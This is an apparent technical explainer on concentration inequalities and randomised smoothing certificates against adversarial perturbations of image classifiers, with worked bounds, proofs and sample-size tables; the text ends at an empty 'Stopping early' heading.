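# Concentration inequalities and dimension factors in robustness guarantees for randomised neural networks

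## What is randomised inference, and what can a concentration inequality say about it?

Randomised inference means running a trained model several times on the same input, with fresh randomness each time, and combining the results by a vote or an average. A concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity, such as the tally of that vote, lies far from its mean or median. A few hundred or a few thousand runs can only estimate how the model behaves on average, and a concentration inequality limits how far off that estimate is likely to be. Much of this work concerns robustness, where researchers want to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's answer.

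### Classifiers, attacks and distances

Here, a classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Neural networks classify ordinary photographs well but do much worse on photographs altered to fool them. An adversarial perturbation is a list of changes δ, too small for a person to see, that makes the network return a wrong class when added to the input x. Many defences against these perturbations are heuristic, and stronger attacks later defeated most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). This is why there is interest in defences that come with a proof.

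A proof needs a definition of "slight", and two are in common use. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8, in an example from Cohen and colleagues. Spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in the photograph, it comes to less than one step each. The ℓ∞ norm does not depend on how many numbers change. Shifting every number by 8 steps gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, about 0.03, and an ℓ2 norm of about 12. The ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ∞ norm, and √d is about 388 here.

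### Where the randomness enters

The base classifier is the original network, before any randomness is averaged out. One place to add randomness is the input. Cohen and colleagues add Gaussian noise ε, meaning an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each of the d numbers, and define a new classifier g by

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier picks most often under noise. Randomised smoothing builds g and certifies it from noisy samples. The certificate is a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter g's answer.

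The noise can also go into the weights, the numbers in the network that training sets. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, start from a classifier that adds Gaussian noise u to the weights w and returns the class predicted most often across draws of u. They then add noise to the input too and take the vote over both sources of noise. The theory they build on also covers the Gibbs classifier, which draws one set of weights per query and returns its prediction without a vote. Its error rate is the average over draws, whereas a vote can still be correct when a minority of draws are wrong.

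Language models have a built-in source of randomness in their decoding. They write an answer piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution over possible continuations, so the same prompt and weights can produce different answers. A user can draw forty answers and keep the most common one, or average a numerical score over them.

The arithmetic is the same wherever the noise is added. For a fixed input and class, let X = 1 if a run returns that class and X = 0 otherwise. Each run is then a toss of a biased coin, with unknown probability p that X = 1. The user sees only p̂, the share of runs that returned the class. The smoothed classifier depends on the true p, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so what the user can infer about the classifier depends on the gap between p̂ and p.

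### From Markov to Bernstein

The weakest tool is Markov's inequality. For any random quantity X that is never negative, and any t > 0,

P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X] / t,

where E[X] is the mean. If X reached t more often than this, those cases alone would push the mean above E[X]. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, applies it to ten tosses of a fair coin. The mean number of heads is 5, so the probability of eight or more is at most 5/8. The true value is about 0.055. Worse, the bound on an average does not improve with more tosses, since the mean of the average stays where it is.

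Markov's inequality becomes useful when applied to a function of X rather than to X itself. Applied to the squared distance from the mean, it gives Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a deviation of at least t by the variance divided by t². Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, so the bound shrinks slowly as n grows.

The Chernoff method replaces the square by an exponential. Let S be the sum of the n deviations X − p, and pick any λ > 0. The event S ≥ nε is the same as the event that exp(λS) ≥ exp(λnε), and Markov's inequality bounds its probability by E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnε). Because the runs are independent, the mean of exp(λS) splits into a product of n factors, one for each run. For values between 0 and 1 each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The bound is therefore exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), and it is smallest at λ = 4ε. Putting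 that in gives Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. For n independent values in [0,1] with mean p,

P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and the same bound holds for deviations downwards. The exponential makes an enormous difference once n is large. For 800 or more heads in 1,000 fair tosses, Chebyshev's inequality gives about 0.003 and Hoeffding's gives less than 10⁻⁷⁸. The inequality also holds at every finite n, unlike the central limit theorem, which describes only what happens as n goes to infinity.

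Hoeffding's bound uses nothing about the values except their range. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, show what this costs with a variable that is nearly always 0 and only occasionally +1 or −1. Say it is nonzero 1% of the time, and add up 1,000 copies. For the chance that the sum reaches 50 in either direction, Hoeffding's inequality gives a useless 0.57. Bernstein's inequality gives about 10⁻²⁰, because it takes the variance v into account. For averages of values in [0,1] it reads

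P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε² / (2v + 2ε/3)).

The variance of such a value is at most 1/4, and with v = 1/4 and small ε this bound is nearly the same as Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the worst possible variance. A coin that lands the same way 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01, so if a model answers this consistently, its user can expect to estimate p more precisely.

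We also need the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. This is why the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality has a factor of 2 in front. The factor grows when there are more events to cover, such as one for each class.

### Reading off a confidence bound

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 noisy runs return "cat". How small could p be? The user first chooses a failure probability α, the largest allowed chance that the sampling step yields a false guarantee. Cohen and colleagues mostly use α = 0.001. Setting exp(−2nε²) equal to α and solving for ε gives

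ε = √(ln(1/α) / 2n) = √(6.91 / 2,000) ≈ 0.059.

The lower confidence bound on p is 0.900 − 0.059 = 0.841. A lower confidence bound is a limit computed from samples that exceeds the true value with at most a stated probability, here one in a thousand. Since 0.841 is above one half, no other class can be more probable, and the smoothed classifier's answer is "cat".

Bernstein's inequality should give a better bound, but it requires the variance, which the user does not know. If the variance were known to be v = 0.09, that of a coin with bias 0.9, the bound would rise to 0.862. Otherwise the user has to estimate the variance from the same runs and allow for error in that estimate. Seldin gives the resulting formula, the empirical Bernstein inequality, in which the margin is √(2v̂ ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)), where v̂ is the estimated variance. For 900 agreeing runs out of 1,000, the allowance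 for error cancels most of the gain.

For yes-or-no outcomes there is a sharper route. The kl inequality, also in Seldin's book, keeps every value of p for which

p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln(1/α)/n,

and takes the smallest of them as the lower bound. The left side measures how poorly a coin of bias p accounts for the observed share p̂. The resulting bound is never looser than Hoeffding's, and working directly with the exact binomial distribution improves on it only a little.

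| Inequality (α = 0.001, n = 1,000) | Lower bound on p, 900 runs agree | Lower bound on p, 990 runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Chebyshev, taking the variance as 1/4 | 0.400 | 0.490 |
| Hoeffding | 0.841 | 0.931 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.845 | 0.960 |
| kl | 0.861 | 0.973 |

The choice of inequality matters most when nearly all the runs agree. With 990 agreeing runs, Hoeffding's bound allows the model to return something else up to 7% of the time, while the kl bound reduces that to under 3% with the same data.

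### Two meanings of "concentration"

So far, "concentration" has referred to averages, with p̂ settling near p as the number of runs grows. Mathematicians also use the word in "concentration of measure", the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to put nearly all their mass close to any set of substantial probability. Vitali Milman developed this idea in the early 1970s from earlier work by Paul Lévy. Concentration of measure is a property of the input space and does not depend on running a model.

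Bandeira and colleagues introduce concentration of measure with the example of an orange. Shrinking the radius of a d-dimensional ball by a fraction ε multiplies its volume by (1 − ε)ᵈ, so in 1,000 dimensions, removing a peel as thick as 1% of the radius leaves only 0.004% of the orange. They also consider a ball cut in half. If the ball has radius 1 and as many dimensions as the photograph has numbers, and one half is marked, their formula shows that at most about two trillionths of the ball's volume lies in the unmarked half more than 0.02 from the cut. Nearly all of the unmarked half is therefore within 0.02 of the marked half.

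Gaussian noise behaves similarly. Its density is highest at zero, but in high dimensions its length is nearly constant at σ√d, so it is almost never close to zero. With σ = 0.5 and d = 150,528, σ√d is about 194, and by a tail bound in the same book, the length is within 0.7% of this figure with probability at least 99.8%. The attacks under study have ℓ2 norms of around 1, so the defender's noise is far longer than the perturbation it is meant to mask.

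The mathematics of the two meanings overlaps. Bandeira and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that a random point of a high-dimensional cube lies far from the centre. The independent terms in their sum are the coordinates of one point, whereas in a vote they are separate runs. The number of runs n and the dimension d still have different effects. More runs narrow the gap between p̂ and p without changing the geometry. A larger image changes the geometry, but 900 votes out of 1,000 still give a confidence bound of 0.841, because d does not appear in that calculation.

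### What the bound rests on, and what it is about

The proof uses independence to split the mean of exp(λS) into a product. Seldin stresses that without independence the bound itself can fail, not just the proof, because the average may never approach its mean. Reusing the random seed is an easy way to cause this. A thousand runs with identical noise all return the same class, so p̂ is 0 or 1, but the formula still gives a margin of 0.059. Some forms of dependence are harmless. Hoeffding showed that his inequality also covers draws without replacement from a finite list, where a run of high values makes low ones more likely to follow.

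The distribution must also stay fixed, so the input, the weights, the noise level and the class under test must all be settled before the counting starts. If an operator updates the model halfway through, the average describes a mixture of two models, and possibly neither is the one that users get. For a given model and input, p is a fixed number and only the runs are random, so the one-in-a-thousand risk is that this batch of runs was unrepresentative.

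The calculation does not use the correct answer, so Cohen and colleagues guarantee only that, with probability at least 1 − α, their prediction procedure either abstains or returns the class that the smoothed classifier g would return. If the base classifier mistakes a particular cat for a dog under 90% of noise draws, a thousand runs will establish with great confidence that g's answer is "dog". Researchers check whether that answer is right by comparing it with labelled test data.

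The bound also applies only to the input x. An attacker who submits x + δ shifts the centre of the noise, and the thousand runs at x do not estimate the probability of "cat" around the new centre. Bounding that probability from the runs at x requires a limit on how much a shift of a given length can change a probability under Gaussian noise.

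## How does a vote under noise become a guarantee against a chosen attack?

Suppose for now that the vote shares at x are known exactly, without sampling error. Let cA be the class that the base classifier returns most often under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, with vote share pA. An attack δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the original and shifted noise distributions overlap heavily, so a region of inputs that contains 99% of the original must also contain a good part of the shifted one. A certificate quantifies this minimum overlap, and the certified radius R is the attack length up to which cA provably keeps more votes than any other class.

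### A certificate from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first proof of this kind, and they took its main tool from research on databases. Differential privacy is a property of randomised computations. It requires that altering one record of a database barely changes the distribution of the output, so that nobody can work out from the output what the record contained. A randomised algorithm M is (β, γ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

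P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + γ.

This report uses β and γ where privacy researchers write ε and δ, because ε and δ already stand for the noise and the perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Two images count as neighbours if they differ by at most L in the chosen norm. If a classifier's noisy output is private in this sense, changing the image by at most L can have only a limited effect on that output.

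The inequality carries over from probabilities to averages of scores between 0 and 1, and therefore to vote shares. Applied to the leading class, it says that the share after the attack is at least (pA − γ)/e^β. Applied to a rival with share pB, it says that the rival's share after the attack is at most e^β · pB + γ. The leader stays ahead if the lower limit exceeds the upper one, which rearranges to

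pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ.

This condition has no failure probability, even when γ is above zero, unless the user has to estimate pA and pB.

A standard result from the privacy literature connects β and γ to the noise. Gaussian noise on the pixels gives privacy for changes of ℓ2 norm L if σ = L√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β, provided that β is at most 1. The user may choose whichever β and γ make L largest. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the best permitted choice is β = 1. The condition then allows γ up to 0.246, which gives L = 0.5/√(2 ln(1.25/0.246)), or about 0.28.

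The privacy route is practical because any further computation on a private output leaves it private. The noise can therefore go into an early layer of the network, or into a separate network placed in front, and the guarantee still holds for the final answer. Lecuyer and colleagues used this to protect Inception, Google's large image classifier, without retraining it from scratch. They trained a small noisy network to reproduce its own input, put it in front of Inception and briefly adjusted the combination. They tested it on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Their certified accuracy, the share of test inputs classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size, was 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. To their knowledge, no certified defence had previously worked on a network and dataset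 of that size.

### The exact radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter dropped the privacy inequality and worked out exactly how far the vote share can fall. Their theorem applies to any base classifier f, even one that is itself random. Suppose that f(x + ε) = cA with probability at least pA, and that every other class has probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Then the smoothed classifier returns cA at x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

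R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation, and Φ(a) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a vote share into a number of standard deviations. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and the value grows without limit as the share approaches 1. The theorem requires only a lower limit for pA and an upper limit for pB, both of which confidence bounds supply.

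With two classes, pB = 1 − pA. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − pA) = −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, four times what the privacy argument gives for the same votes. With more classes, the leading class does not need a majority. If its share is 0.45 and no rival has more than 0.20, the guarantee still holds out to a radius of 0.18 at the same noise level.

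Bai Li and colleagues published a proof in 2018, between these two results, that uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Cohen and colleagues restated both earlier guarantees in their own notation, so the three are easy to compare. The radii below are for σ = 0.5 and assume that a single rival class receives all the remaining votes.

| Vote share pA | Differential privacy | Rényi divergence | Exact worst case |
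|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The radii in the privacy column hardly increase above pA = 0.99. The noise formula holds only for β up to 1, which caps the radius at 0.57σ even if the vote is unanimous.

### Why the worst classifier is a half-space

For two classes, let A be the region of inputs that f assigns to cA. Let X = x + ε be the noisy input before the attack and Y = x + δ + ε the noisy input after it. The vote share before the attack is P(X ∈ A) = pA. Nothing else is known about A, so the task is to find the smallest value of P(Y ∈ A) over all regions with that starting share.

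Begin by comparing the two densities. At a point z, the density of Y divided by the density of X is

exp( (δᵀ(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ² ),

where δᵀ(z − x) is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. This sum is ‖δ‖ times the distance from x to z measured along the direction of the attack. Movement at right angles to δ leaves the ratio unchanged, and movement along δ raises it.

Next, construct the worst region. It should hold a share pA of the old cloud and as little as possible of the new one, so it should consist of the points where the ratio is lowest. Those are the points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Such a region is a half-space, and the one with the right share is

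H = {z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(pA)}.

An exchange argument shows that no region A with probability at least pA under X has a lower probability under Y than H. Suppose first that A has probability exactly pA under X, as H does. Then the part of A outside H and the part of H outside A have the same probability m under X. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of H. Outside H the ratio is above t, so the part that belongs only to A has probability at least tm under Y. Inside H the ratio is at most t, so the part that belongs only to H has probability at most tm under Y. The two regions share the rest, so P(Y ∈ A) ≥ P(Y ∈ H). The inequality still holds if A has probability greater than pA under X.

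Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson used this argument in 1933 to find the best statistical test between two hypotheses. The best way to decide whether a single noisy point came from X or from Y is to set a threshold on the density ratio. Any classifier's region A defines a test between X and Y, so no network can separate the two clouds better than H does.

The last step is to compute the share that H keeps. Under X, the position along the direction of δ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Under Y its mean is ‖δ‖ and its standard deviation is still σ. The boundary of H lies at σΦ⁻¹(pA), so

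P(Y ∈ H) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA), and the two-class case is proved.

In the worked example, an attack of length 0.5 can lower the share from 0.99 to 0.91 at worst, and one of length 1.0 can lower it to 0.63. At length 1.16 the share may fall to 0.5. At 1.5 it may fall as low as 0.25, in which case the rival would win easily.

For more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each rival class. A rival's share of the vote grows most when its region is a half-space in the direction of the attack, and its share after the attack is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leading class stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the R in the theorem.

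The formula also shows why the privacy argument gives a weaker bound. For a fixed attack length, the lowest possible share after the attack is a curved function of the share before it. The privacy inequality replaces that curve with a straight line below it, with slope set by β and offset by γ. A good choice of β and γ brings the line close to the curve at one point, but under the standard noise formula the two never quite touch.

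### The same radius from a limit on slope

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius differently, by bounding how quickly the vote share can change as the input moves. Let p(x), the smoothed score of a class, be the probability that f(x + ε) returns that class. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. They proved that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier f.

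For the proof, take σ = 1 and let f be 1 where the base classifier returns the class and 0 elsewhere. The slope of p in a unit direction u is the average of f(x + ε) · uᵀε over the noise ε. For a given p, this average is largest when f is 1 exactly where uᵀε is largest, which is again a half-space. The maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is the slope of p divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1.

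The Lipschitz form explains the factor of one half in Cohen and colleagues' radius. An attack of length ‖δ‖ can lower the leading class's Φ⁻¹ value by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise a rival's by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so an attack must have length at least σ/2 times the original gap to close it. The Lipschitz form is also slightly more general than the original theorem because it holds for any base function with values between 0 and 1, so it covers networks that output a score for each class as well as those that vote for a single class.

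Measuring votes through Φ⁻¹ removes a cap on the radius that comes from bounding the slope of p directly. Salman and colleagues also bound that slope, by √(2/π) when σ = 1, which gives a radius of at most 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote. Their half-space calculation allows a constant half as large, since φ is never higher than 1/√(2π), but the radius would still be at most 1.25σ. A single limit on the slope has to allow for the steepest case, an evenly split vote. When nearly all the votes agree, p can change only slowly. An attack just large enough to bring a share of 0.99 down to 0.90 could bring a share of 0.90 down to 0.59. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, both drops are the same size.

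### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Half-spaces are the extreme case in an older theorem too. The classical isoperimetric inequality says that among all shapes of a given volume, the ball has the least surface. If probability under Gaussian noise takes the place of volume, half-spaces take the place of balls. For a set A, let A_t be the set of all points less than a distance t from some point of A. As Latała states it in *On some inequalities for Gaussian measures*, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality says that if a standard Gaussian point lands in A with probability Φ(a), then

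P(point lands in A_t) ≥ Φ(a + t) for all t ≥ 0,

with equality when A is a half-space. For a set that catches half of the noise, a = 0. Setting t = 2.33 shows that at least 99% of the noise then falls within 2.33 standard deviations of the set, in any number of dimensions. This is concentration of measure in its sharpest form for Gaussian noise.

Christer Borell proved the inequality in the 1970s, and Vladimir Sudakov and Boris Tsirelson proved it independently in the same decade. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) traces both proofs to Paul Lévy's earlier inequality for the surface of a sphere. Sergey Bobkov found another proof in 1997, which starts from an inequality about functions of +1s and −1s and uses the central limit theorem to extend it to Gaussian noise.

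The certificate does not follow simply from applying the isoperimetric inequality to a decision region, although Φ(a + t) looks very much like the formula for a rival's share after an attack, with t in the role of ‖δ‖/σ. The inequality bounds the probability of A_t, which extends A in every direction at once, whereas an attacker shifts the noise in only one. A large probability for A_t does not by itself determine how much probability A keeps after a single shift.

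For very small t, the inequality becomes a statement about surface area, with each piece of boundary weighted by the density of the noise. A set of probability p has a surface area of at least φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Mossel and Neeman (2012), in *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space*, review several proofs that half-spaces attain this minimum. In Salman and colleagues' argument, the same quantity is a maximum, the steepest slope that a smoothed score can have. Both hold because the boundary of a half-space, though as small as possible, all faces the same way, so moving the noise towards it gains probability along its whole length. A region with a crumpled boundary has more surface, but a shift gains probability in some places and loses it in others.

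### In what sense the bound is tight

Cohen and colleagues proved in a second theorem that their radius R cannot be improved without knowing more about the network than its vote shares at x. If pA + pB ≤ 1, then for every δ longer than R there is a base classifier with exactly these vote shares at x whose smoothed version no longer returns cA at x + δ. It is the classifier from the proof, in which the leader and the rival each occupy a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Since this works for every direction, the perturbations that can be certified from the vote shares alone form exactly a ball.

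For some classifiers, the certified radius is also the true distance to the nearest change of answer. Take a two-class linear classifier that returns the sign of wᵀx + b, with fixed weights w and offset b. Its decision boundary is flat, and smoothing leaves its answers unchanged. Cohen and colleagues show that its certified radius at x is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary. This radius doesn't depend on the noise level σ, because doubling σ lowers pA by just enough to keep σΦ⁻¹(pA) the same.

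A neural network's decision regions can have any shape, so the certified radius may be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example with a single input number and σ = 1. The base classifier returns −1 on a band around zero and +1 everywhere else. If the band runs from −0.613 to 0.613, then at x = 0 about 46% of the noise lands in the band, so +1 wins with 54% of the votes. Moving the input in either direction puts less of the noise in the band and increases +1's margin. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 for every input, so no attack of any size can change its output. Yet the certified radius at zero is Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.1. Adjusting the band's width can make this radius arbitrarily small while the true radius remains infinite.

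The certificate is so pessimistic here because the losing votes lie on both sides of x, but the theorem must also hold when they all lie on one side, where a single attack could reach them. The count would be 54 votes to 46 in either case. Researchers investigate where real networks fall between the flat boundary and the band by attacking smoothed classifiers at radii beyond the certified one.

Even with a tight bound, a user can be mistaken about which input is protected. In the position paper *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out that a deployed classifier computes its certificate around whatever image it receives, and an attacker may already have altered that image. An altered image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong can still have a certified radius. If the received image has a radius of 1.16, no alteration smaller than that can have changed the answer, since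 the original image would lie within the certified ball. But this helps only if the defender has reason to think the attacker stayed within that limit.

### Where is the dimension?

The formula for R contains σ, pA and pB but not d, the number of input coordinates. A 99% vote at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.16 whether the input is a list of ten numbers or a photograph with 150,528. The radius does not depend on d because an attack shifts the noise along only one line. In the d − 1 directions at right angles to that line, the noise has the same distribution before and after the attack, so those directions cancel from the density ratio and leave only a one-dimensional Gaussian. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is likewise independent of d.

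The dimension can still affect the guarantee through σ and pA, which the theorem takes as given. For pA to be large, the network has to recognise the image under noise of level σ, and how much noise it can tolerate may well depend on the size of the image. Cohen and colleagues argue that this dependence favours large images, because their content survives stronger noise.

The guarantee is more sensitive to the choice of norm. Shifting every number in the photograph by 8 steps produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 12, more than ten times the radius in the example. Lecuyer and colleagues met this difficulty when they extended their certificate to attacks limited in the ℓ∞ norm. One of the bounds they used for noise placed after the first layer contains a factor of √d, and they concluded from their tests that a practical defence against ℓ∞ attacks would need tighter bounds.

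## How many noisy samples does the guarantee need?

The formula for the certified radius uses the true vote share pA, which a user can only estimate by running the network. Fewer runs give a lower confidence bound on pA and therefore a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which became the standard number. Later researchers have tried to use fewer, and in 2026 some eliminated sampling at certification time.

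### The sampling procedure

Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure, Certify, works as follows.

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image x.
2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at the smoothed classifier's answer.
3. Run the base classifier on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
4. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound b on the class's vote share, with failure probability α = 0.001.
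5. If b is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(b). Otherwise abstain.

The user needs the first batch to choose a class before counting the votes that test it. With a single batch, the same votes would be used to choose the class and to test it. If two classes each had a 50% chance of getting any given vote, either could pull ahead by luck, and the chance of a false certificate could reach 2α. If the user picks the wrong class from the first batch, that class will almost never have a clear majority among 100,000 fresh votes, so the procedure will almost always abstain.

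Step 5 assumes that a single rival receives all the remaining votes, so one confidence bound is enough. Certify therefore cannot certify a class with less than half the votes, although the theorem allows it. A separate bound on the runner-up would remove this limit, but α would have to be split between the two bounds.

The failure probability applies to each image separately, so Cohen and colleagues could expect at most 0.5 false certificates on average among the 500 ImageNet photographs they certified. Each photograph took 110 seconds on one graphics card. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, took 15 seconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 images at the ImageNet rate would take more than 1,500 hours.

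A user who wants the smoothed classifier's answer but not a radius can run Predict, a procedure that takes less compute. It counts the votes for the two leading classes and tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced the leader's advantage. If the two classes share 100 votes and α is 0.001, the leader needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 runs, Predict took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 runs, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

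An attacker can exploit these abstentions, which the certificate does not rule out. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius may reduce the leading class's share to just over one half. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same, but Predict can no longer establish that answer and will usually abstain.

### What the choice of bound costs

Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 votes go to the guessed class and σ = 0.5. The radius then depends on which inequality step 4 uses.

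| Bound on the vote share (α = 0.001) | Lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.9841 | 1.074 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.9886 | 1.138 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| None (raw share, no guarantee) | 0.9900 | 1.163 |

Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, which is computed from the binomial distribution without an intermediate inequality. For each possible share p, one computes the probability that a coin of bias p gives at least 99,000 heads in 100,000 tosses. The bound is the smallest p at which this probability reaches α. For yes-or-no votes, no other bound based only on the count is higher.

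Hoeffding's margin here is 0.0059, nearly six times the Clopper–Pearson margin of 0.0010, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible variance. The difference has a large effect on the radius because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Its slope is about 37 at a share of 0.99, compared with 2.5 at one half, so the same error in the share reduces the radius about fifteen times as much. If all 100,000 votes agreed, the gap between the radii would be wider still, with 2.52σ from Hoeffding's inequality and 3.81σ from Clopper–Pearson.

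### The ceiling on the radius

Even the Clopper–Pearson bound limits what a finite sample can certify. Consider a network that returns the same class for every possible input. Its true vote share is 1 and no attack can change its answer, so the true radius is infinite. The user, however, sees only n votes that all agree. A coin of bias p would also give n heads in a row with probability pⁿ, so the data cannot rule out any p for which pⁿ is above α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius that Certify can return is

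σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound on the share is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. The table gives the ceiling for other sample sizes, and the Clopper–Pearson radius when 99% of the votes agree.

| Samples n | Ceiling, all votes agree | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Radius at σ = 0.5, 99% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.75 | 0.674 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 | 1.106 |
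| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 | 1.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 | 1.157 |

Each tenfold increase in samples raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than the one before. The share of votes that the samples could have missed is about ln(1/α)/n, or 6.9/n at α = 0.001, while the tail of the bell curve shrinks roughly like exp(−r²/2) at r standard deviations, so the ceiling grows only about as fast as σ√(2 ln n). Cohen and colleagues say certifying 4σ takes around 100,000 samples, but the exact calculation gives about 218,000, and 5σ would take 24 million.

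In nearly every graph of certified accuracy against radius, the curve slopes down gently and then drops to zero at a single point, because no image can have a certificate beyond the ceiling, however stable the network is. With 100,000 samples, the drop comes at radius 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5. One entry in Cohen and colleagues' summary table is therefore probably a mistake, since it lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 with σ = 0.5.

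The failure probability α has little effect on the ceiling because it enters through its logarithm. With 100,000 samples, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy barely changed when they varied α.

### A bound that spends its whole failure probability

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson bound, though often called exact, is conservative for most values of the true share p. A count out of n votes can take only n + 1 values, so there are n + 1 possible bounds. With two votes and α = 0.05, for example, the bound is 0, 0.025 or 0.224. If p is 0.5, none of these is too high, so the procedure never fails, although the user has allowed it to fail 5% of the time. With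 n votes, the largest possible bound is α^(1/n), so the procedure never fails when p is above that value.

Voráček removes the slack with an idea that W. L. Stevens proposed in 1950. The user draws a random number W between 0 and 1, and takes as the bound the smallest p for which

P(more than k votes) + W · P(exactly k votes) > α,

where k is the observed count and the probabilities are those of a coin with bias p. Setting W = 1 gives back the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one. Voráček proves that the failure probability is then exactly α for every p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the result that also singled out the half-space as the worst classifier, no other valid method is better at excluding shares that are too low.

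The gain is usually small. When all 100,000 votes agree, W = 0.5 raises the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and W = 0.01 raises it to about 4.1σ. If W falls below α, the bound rises to 1 and the certified radius is infinite. The guarantee still holds, because this happens only once in a thousand draws and the user has accepted that risk, but two users with identical votes can get very different radii. Redrawing W until a favourable value turns up would void the guarantee.

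### Stopping early

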